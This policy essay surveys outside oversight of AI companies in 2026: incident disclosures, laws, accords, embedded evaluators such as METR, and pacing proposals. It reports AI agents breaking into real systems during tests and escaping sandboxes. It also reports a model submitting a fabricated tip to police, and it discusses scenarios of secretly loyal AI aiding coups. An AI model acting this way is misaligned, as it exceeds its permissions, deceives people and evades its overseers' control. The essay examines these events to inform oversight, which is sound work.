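After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and announced on 30 July that three of its models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm, Irregular, had left the tests connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reported that by September Anthropic had searched 481 million transcripts and the number of incidents had risen to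 four, all in tests built by Irregular. Involving an outside firm is evidently not enough to provide a safeguard, since Irregular was there to help run the tests and had no authority over Anthropic.

On 9 October Anthropic published a further report, and one item in it drew most of the attention. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that Anthropic sells to businesses, had been inventing and performing tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On a page about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia, it used a police form to submit a made-up tip saying that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide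 Tip* (2026).

The tip did little damage, because the police department's system marked it as spam and nobody investigated it. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quoted their reminder that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

Anthropic learned only on 28 September, from its logs, that its AI model had sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). By then ten weeks had passed, and the company made the incident public eleven days later. Some coverage gave the impression that Anthropic had knowingly withheld the story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the authorities criticised it for taking two months to report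 the incident. The timeline makes the company look more honest than that coverage suggested, but less in control. Its July review could not have caught the tip because it covered only cybersecurity tests, and the model sent the tip during an ordinary browsing exercise.

The episode is probably the year's best evidence for trusting a company's disclosures. The police had not noticed the tip, so Anthropic could almost certainly have kept the incident secret. Instead it disclosed the incident along with more serious ones, in which its models had exploited software flaws on outside servers and worked around restrictions on paid data. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which must slow its work, until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

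The same facts should worry anyone who wants more than trust. The public saw nothing in August, and it would also have seen nothing if Anthropic's leaders had been less scrupulous. The Philadelphia police can confirm that they received one false tip, but not that Anthropic found all the others. Anthropic will also decide for itself when its monitoring is good enough to restore internet access. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that an industry-wide slowdown should be "legible and verifiable", but outsiders cannot yet verify a company's search of its own logs.

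### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 12 September, Altman promised that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three researchers who worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood during their visit. Jasmine Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI so that safety can catch up.

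Balesni, Korbak and Wang all said that OpenAI's official reasons for firing them were pretexts. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally, without details, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. Wang said the official reason for her dismissal was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

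They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR and retreat from Altman's promise. On 8 October they posted a letter to the company's safety leaders, asking OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor what models do. They also warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

OpenAI rejected all of this. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) quoted the company's statement that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI told NPR that each of the researchers had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It said it was still committed to outside evaluators. An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI "strongly"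 agreed with the researchers' recommendations, and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

A company that holds dangerous technology has to enforce rules about confidential information, and caring about safety doesn't excuse anyone from them. Wang's explanation accounts for her access to the inbox, but neither side has published evidence of what she did with that access. OpenAI may have good reasons to withhold the details, including the researchers' privacy. But three people who dealt with safety lost their jobs in the same week, and two of them had been involved in the most embarrassing investigation in the company's history. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quoted a campaigner who contrasted their departures with Altman's calls for a slowdown.

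Like the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, the company dismissed people over a breach of trust, published no examples, and asked the public to accept its judgement. The public can't tell who is right without documents it hasn't seen.

Korbak's job was to talk to METR, and he says OpenAI dismissed him because of how he did it. Whoever is right about the dismissals, a cautious employee will tell outside evaluators as little as possible unless OpenAI tells its remaining staff what is allowed. Those evaluators depend on staff to explain which records exist and what they mean. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

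### How employees made Greg Brockman back down

OpenAI's staff had more success against their president, Brockman, that autumn. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It campaigned in the 2026 midterm elections against candidates who wanted stricter AI regulation and limits on new data centres. The committee said that Brockman and his wife had promised it $50 million, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026).

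Brockman was entitled to give his own money. But OpenAI's chairman had publicly agreed that AI needs effective regulation, while Brockman, the company's president, was spending money to defeat people who proposed regulation. Many employees objected. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, used internal messages to describe the dispute, which went back at least to 1 June, when Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed staff a draft blog post on the company's approach to AI policy and politics. At the end of September, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million and called the affair "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

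This suggests that people inside an AI company can restrain its leaders. The employees who had brought Altman back in 2023 also made a senior executive change course, this time in support of regulation, though criticism from outside the company may have influenced Brockman too. Their victory was modest because the first $25 million was gone, the election was five weeks away, and the committee had other rich backers, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

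The employees also knew about the donation, because super PACs must disclose their donors. They often lack such information. In late May, for example, no comparable rule required anyone to tell most of them that agents were getting out of their sandboxes.

### David Robinson's comparison with nuclear power

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, and his job included explaining the company's precautions to outsiders. He resigned and gave his reasons in *The Atlantic* in early October. Constantin quotes his view that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", a method Robinson thought too dangerous for the systems it now builds. His main example was OpenAI's failure to stop its agents from going rogue during tests.

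Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working and said they tried to make good choices. But he said the company was sprinting "from one launch to the next" and failing to take the care he believed it needed. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that a single human mistake cannot cause a disaster. He wrote that AI companies do not know how to work like that, "but other people do".

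OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Much of this fits what it had announced in August, and some of it is what Robinson was asking for. The disagreement is about whether a company can add such safeguards while keeping to its launch schedule.

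The comparison with nuclear power has limits. Engineers understand how reactors fail far better than how AI agents do, and a reactor's design stays the same for decades, whereas OpenAI replaces its models every few months. Slow planning has also made nuclear power expensive, and some people think the public lost more from that than it gained. But the July intrusion is close to the kind of accident that Robinson's backups are for. The sandbox failed, the monitoring did not raise the alarm in time, and a warning from one team did not reach another. All of these layers belonged to OpenAI, whereas an American nuclear plant also has an on-site government inspector whom the owner cannot dismiss.

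## Outside checks on AI companies by December 2026

No frontier AI company has a resident government inspector of that kind. The companies are subject to a few laws, which mostly require them to report information to officials, and to a larger number of agreements they are free to leave.

### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, the milder bill that Toner praised in 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who uses more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, but its main duties fall on developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more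 than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

A company now breaks the law if it violates its own published framework. But the company still writes the framework, and it can legally weaken a rule if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A chief executive who no longer wanted to follow a safeguard could therefore rewrite the framework before a launch, much as Anthropic changed its security standard in May 2025, and publish an explanation.

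SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally, as Toner had urged Congress to do in federal law. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

They must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if somebody dies or is hurt, and nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A model that deceives its developer to get round its controls also counts, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have argued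 either way about whether the July incident qualified, and it would have been the first to decide. It is also unclear when the 15 days would have started, because one team saw the agents leaving messages in May and others did not understand what this meant.

Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The fine alone would hardly deter a company with Anthropic's cash reserves. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may have more effect, because the law protects safety staff who report a violation.

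*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should apply SB 53, explains that because companies hold most of the technical knowledge, the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and public bodies then check what they say. So far the state relies more on trust than on checking. SB 53 gives no official the right to enter a company or test a model, and the report concludes that California still has to improve its ability to carry out evaluations and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. Since working on the report, one of its writers has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, another has moved to Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Few people can do this work, so the state has to hire from the same small group as the companies it oversees.

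New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders agreed to rewrite it, and the final text closely follows California's SB 53. The version lawmakers first passed would have barred a company from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. The final version drops that ban and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It is stricter than SB 53 on incidents, which companies must report within 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises New York's banks and insurers. Illinois has also adopted a framework inspired by SB 53, according to Ziosi and colleagues. Neither California's law nor New York's lets officials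 stop a launch because they think the model is too dangerous.

### The European Union's powers and the research exemption

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules on 2 August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group. That threshold is one-tenth of California's.

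The Commission can demand documents, examine a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, that would be $1.5 billion. The final decision belongs to people whom no AI company appoints, so it does not depend on a chief executive remaining committed to safety. They still have reasons to hesitate, including a shortage of technical staff and the likely reaction in Washington.

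Lawyers disagree about whether these powers cover the accidents of 2026. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the Act did not cover such testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Read broadly, this exclusion covers anything an unreleased model does during a test, even breaking into another company's computers.

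There are good arguments against reading the exclusion so broadly. The same provision does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and a test that reaches a stranger's server is certainly no longer confined to the laboratory. The companies can answer that this wording refers to planned trials, whereas OpenAI believed its agents were in a sandbox. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to address risks from the models' "development" as well as their sale or use, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. Some of the models involved were also already on the market. Anthropic was selling Claude Haiku 4.5 to businesses when the model sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police, so the exclusion fits that case poorly.

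Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, so the Commission evidently does not regard the exemption as decisive. If the companies win the argument, the strictest law in force will place the fewest requirements on models that developers never sell and use only to build the next one.

### Agreements with the White House and in Paris

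The federal government has relied on agreements. On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was weighing whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

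The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published some after the companies met with its AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

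Auditors compare what a company does with a standard, but under this timetable the companies will hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and those standards will be internal. The timetable sets no date for finishing or publishing an audit. It also lets each company pick its own auditor, whereas Toner, when she asked Congress for audits in 2024, wanted a federal authority to license the auditors. The board committees will also vary in strength. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release, but at Meta and SpaceX the chief executive can replace any director.

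The accord still has some value because it covers Meta and SpaceX, whose leaders face less resistance from their boards than any others in the industry, and because an auditor who resigned or refused to sign a report would attract attention. But a company that missed a deadline would not be breaking the law.

A separate arrangement covers testing before release. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on government access to unreleased models, and officials then drew up a framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, reports that companies may submit an advanced model for government testing up to 30 days before release, and that the threshold for which models qualify is classified. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company that submitted nothing skipped a test or had no qualifying model. The government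 may learn a good deal from these tests, particularly about cyberattacks, where its own agencies have expertise. But the arrangement depends on companies volunteering and on the president staying interested. President Biden's 2023 order had required developers to share safety test results, and Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office (NDTV, *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release*).

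The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November, has more government signatories but looser terms. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". A company could skip a test by deciding that testing was not appropriate. The signatories set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

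### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest example of an outside evaluation inside an AI company took place at Anthropic, though no law required it. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack, studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

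Anthropic expanded METR's access as the work went on. In October it began giving METR's team what it called employee-like access, and six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They still did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

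METR's main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score for each model. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and then, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

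METR also read a private version of the risk report that Anthropic published in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall speed-up above two "seems plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

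The public sentence, though not false, summarized an uncertain estimate confidently and fell on the reassuring side of a round number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. No outsider could have discovered this without seeing the private report, and the finding is the best argument so far for putting evaluators inside companies.

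However, the public has to take much of it on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason, because a description of how Anthropic speeds up its research would help its rivals do the same. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They now rely on METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's, and the two organisations are less likely to be wrong for the same reason than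 two departments of one company would be.

### Who pays the evaluators and who can remove them

Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it requires evaluators to have expertise, hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and with the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is too large to depend on one client's fee, but it also earns money by helping companies adopt Claude, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

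METR avoids the fee but has other ties to AI companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards for financial auditors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, also disputed its independence. METR's November report is some evidence against the charge, since evaluators eager to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have drawn attention to the redactions or to the gap between its public and private estimates.

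Gyges' other objections have held up better. Two or three full-time evaluators cannot watch a company of thousands, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR's access lasts only as long as Anthropic wants it to, although Nolan (2026) called it permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. But bank supervisors have access by law, report to a public agency that can give the bank orders, and stay whether or not the chief executive likes their findings.

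OpenAI's arrangements are less settled. The best-documented outside work there is still the six-day visit by METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face attack. The terms resembled Anthropic's, with no fee, free use of the company's models and a right to redact, and the visitors still corrected OpenAI's account of why the agents acted as they did. Both companies have let outsiders publish conclusions that may have been unwelcome, but either could refuse next time.

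### Proposals for pacing AI development

A total of 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter did not commit any company to act, but the employees who signed it publicly told their employers that someone outside the companies should be able to set the pace.

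Amodei took up the phrase in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack suggested what a more capable swarm of agents might do. He feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

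Amodei proposed that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, since the other two steps need other people's consent. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might also break competition law, so Amodei wanted the government's support. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed his call, but Sacks told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down (Hendrix, 2026, *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that making AI safe was the companies' duty, not Congress's.

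In November, Amodei (2026) asked for a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and wider pacing of the frontier, with government power to block risky training. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so that people had time to find the model's faults before they could carry over. Amodei still opposed a general pause, which he considered infeasible and undesirable.

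How much this would slow a company depends on how often it produces such a model. If each generation took six months and the wait were added on top, a 60-to-90-day limit would stretch the cycle to eight or nine months. Anthropic already observes a 14-day version, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, which would lengthen the same six-month cycle by about 8 percent. The true delay would probably be smaller, because work that does not need the new model could continue during the wait.

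If Amodei changed his mind or Anthropic replaced him, the company could immediately drop a voluntary 14-day wait, but not one required by law. The law would also give evaluators a right to be on site if anyone tried to skip the wait. Amodei is therefore asking Congress to take the decision away from people like himself. Opponents suspect regulatory capture, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The Democrats' control of both houses of Congress from January may improve the proposal's chances, though Trump could veto a bill.

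On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before it passed each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

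OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Perplexity is one divided by the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) it gave to the words that actually came next. A model that typically gave the right word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower score. An inspector could calculate this quickly and with little dispute if every company used the same text and none had trained on it. But reinforcement learning can make a model far better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its agents became more dangerous.

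Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its own future, and that every frontier company should be willing to make this commitment. They also said OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training sandbox. But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that did not. Without those details, and a government or an enforceable contract to back them, the proposal would bind OpenAI only as long as its leaders agreed with it.

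### How the checks compare

The table covers the laws and arrangements in place in December 2026, New York's coming law, and the two most detailed proposals.

| Check | Who is bound | What they must disclose or test | Who verifies it | Penalty | Whose discretion remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, risk summaries, critical incidents | State officials, mostly from the company's documents | Up to $1 million per violation | The company's, since it writes and can amend the framework |
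| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Much the same, with incidents reported within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | The company's, as in California |
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Tests, systemic risks, security, serious incidents | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, and possible withdrawal of the model | The Commission's; the company's too, if the exemption covers internal testing |
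| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal controls, external audit, board review | An auditor the company hires | None | The company's |
| Federal testing before release | Companies that volunteer | Advanced models, up to 30 days before release | Government testers | None | The company's and the president's |
| Paris Call | Ten companies and six countries, voluntarily | Outside testing "where appropriate", incident alerts | Nobody specified | None | Each signatory's |
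| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by its own commitment | Internal data, risk reports and safety practices | METR, subject to redaction | Adverse publicity | Anthropic's, since it can end the access |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI, for one six-day visit | Records of the July attack | METR and Redwood, subject to redaction | Adverse publicity | OpenAI's |
| Amodei's proposed law | Every frontier company, if Congress passes it | Risk assessments, audits, a wait before a new model helps build the next | Embedded evaluators and the government | Government could block training; fines not settled | Congress's, then the regulator's |
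| Altman and Brockman's limits | Companies that agree to them | Proof of safeguards at each capability threshold | Nobody specified | None specified | The companies' |

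## Arguments for and against Toner's claim

Under most of these arrangements, a company's own leaders still decide how much caution is enough. Toner thinks that is dangerous even when the leaders are good people. Her articles and testimony suggest an argument in four steps:

1. The leader of an AI company can make a mistake, deceive people, have a change of heart or lose the job.
2. Competition pushes every leader toward moving faster, so a different leader would face the same pressure.
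3. Some mistakes with advanced AI might be impossible to undo.
4. The safety of AI therefore should not have a single point of failure.

The first step of Toner's argument is hard to dispute. Jensen Huang ran the chipmaker Nvidia for 33 years, and on 29 September 2026 he and other executives joined Trump at the White House to announce the voluntary accord, as Goodman reported in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026). Six weeks later, according to 中国企业家杂志, Nvidia announced his immediate resignation without giving a reason. Nvidia's commitments still stand, but an official who had relied on Huang's personal word would have to start again with the interim chief executive, Colette Kress.

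The second step explains why a better leader would not satisfy Toner. OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their safety policies with less careful rivals in mind, and any successor to Altman or Amodei would face the same rivals.

Toner's argument depends most on its third step, which is also the least certain. If people could repair every mistake, trial and error under an ordinary chief executive would be acceptable, as it is for most products. Nobody has yet seen an irreversible AI disaster, so this step relies on forecasts such as Christiano's.

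The argument also depends on the premise, missing from the list, that adding a check would prevent more harm than it caused. Most of the objections are about that premise.

### An illustrative calculation

In an example with invented numbers, a leader faces ten independent safety decisions and has a 95 percent chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. If an outside reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors, the chance that a given decision goes wrong falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, and the chance that all ten turn out right rises to about 90 percent.

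A reviewer chosen by the leader might be reluctant to object, and so might catch only 20 percent of the errors. Each decision would then have a 4 percent chance of going wrong, and the chance of ten good outcomes would be about 66 percent. That is little better than having no reviewer, but the company could still truthfully announce that an outsider had reviewed every decision.

| Leader and reviewer | Chance that ten decisions all turn out right | Chance that fifty all turn out right |
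|---|---|---|
| Leader right 95% of the time, no reviewer | 60% | 8% |
| Same leader, reviewer catches 20% of errors | 66% | 13% |
| Same leader, reviewer catches 80% of errors | 90% | 61% |
| Leader right 99% of the time, no reviewer | 90% | 61% |
| Same better leader, reviewer catches 80% of errors | 98% | 90% |

The last column also describes five companies that face ten decisions each. Even if each company had a good reviewer, the chance that at least one of them made an uncaught error would be roughly 40 percent.

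A leader who is right 99 percent of the time does as well alone as one who is right 95 percent of the time does with a good reviewer, so the arithmetic does not show that checks are better than character. But the two leaders are hard to tell apart, because the weaker one has a 60 percent chance of getting ten decisions in a row right. Outsiders can more easily find out who appointed a reviewer and what the reviewer is allowed to see.

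The model leaves out wrong vetoes. If the good reviewer also blocked one in ten of the leader's sound decisions, then over ten decisions the reviewer would stop an average of 0.4 bad decisions and 0.95 good ones. The review would be worthwhile only if a bad decision did at least 2.4 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a good one. Releasing an AI model that helps people make biological weapons probably meets that threshold, but most product updates probably don't. Delay is also a drawback, even when the reviewer eventually approves the decision.

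Real decisions are also not independent. If a leader wrongly believes that the company's sandboxes work, ten decisions may go wrong together, and a reviewer given the same mistaken briefing will catch none of the errors.

### One person in command of an AI workforce

The arguments so far concern leaders who make honest mistakes. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, is about leaders who might deliberately use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. It concerns AI systems far more capable than those that existed when Forethought published it in early 2025.

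Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them may refuse an order. AI systems that replaced them could obey one person, which Forethought calls singular loyalty. A system could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. And a few executives or officials could gain exclusive access to the best systems for hacking, designing weapons or planning strategy.

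Each of these makes the others easier. A chief executive who had replaced the research staff with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, and an army could eventually buy weapons that ran on them. Auditors might miss the secret loyalty, particularly if the company's AI was much more capable than theirs.

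This is speculative, and a plot would have to succeed at many stages, but the early stages are less far-fetched. Christiano cited an OpenAI prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, though he thought it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. The employees Lovely described, who made Brockman back down, had influence because OpenAI needed them. A company that could do its research without them would have less reason to listen to them.

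Automation could also conceivably strengthen a board. OpenAI's directors reversed their dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 partly because the staff threatened to leave, and AI systems would not resign. But this would help directors only if the systems obeyed them rather than the chief executive they were trying to dismiss.

Forethought recommends that companies train AI to refuse to help with coups, let independent auditors look for secret loyalties, and design security that works even against senior executives. It also recommends that several groups have access to the most capable systems, and that armies buy AI from more than one supplier. It admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. But it argues that some, such as the terms of a government contract, need another party's consent to change, and that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came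 along. The second point is plausible but hard to test, and protections that rely on it would not stop a determined leader.

### Officials and presidents can fail too

Someone always has to be trusted, and officials do not obviously deserve it more than executives do. Forethought's list of likely plotters includes heads of state and military officials. In one of its scenarios, the US government puts all frontier AI development under one director, who eventually surrounds the White House with combat robots. A new president can also scrap a predecessor's rules, as Trump did with Biden's order on safety tests.

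This objection, which Toner has made herself, is a very good one to putting one official in charge, but a weaker one to giving officials limited powers. An official who can only block a training run cannot use the resulting model to take over a country. He could still demand favours for letting the run go ahead, so companies would need a right to appeal to a court.

A chain of checks can also work without a final checker who never fails. Auditors can expose a company, judges can overrule a regulator, and voters can remove the politicians who wrote the law. For example, two reviewers who each independently caught 80 percent of errors would together miss only 4 percent. If both relied on the same briefing, the second might catch no additional errors.

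### Whether character still matters

The 2023 vote is evidence that character matters. The directors dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, which suggests they thought a chief executive's honesty was important.

Rules also cannot cover everything. Anthropic's leaders revealed the false tip to the Philadelphia police when they could probably have kept it quiet. A leader can obey every disclosure rule and still bury the important result on page 200, so evaluators benefit from an honest one who tells them where to look. On this view, the public should spend more effort on choosing good leaders and less on designing committees.

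This does not refute Toner's claim, because she said only that a plan should not depend on one person's character. The best row in the table has both the better leader and the good reviewer. Checks also help people learn about a leader's character, since welcoming inspection when it is inconvenient is better evidence than an interview. Altman told Fortune that OpenAI should not train or deploy models without a credible case that people can control and monitor them. If he means it, that matters a good deal. But someone still has to decide whether the case is credible, and outside reviewers with no product to launch could make that judgement.

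### Rivals abroad and opinion at home

Trump worries instead that restraint would make the United States lose its lead over China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in September, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

A more careful version of the argument is that if American companies wait for inspectors and Chinese companies do not, the most important decisions may pass to leaders whom Americans cannot inspect at all. The world would then still depend on the judgement of a few people, though the checks would have changed who those people were.

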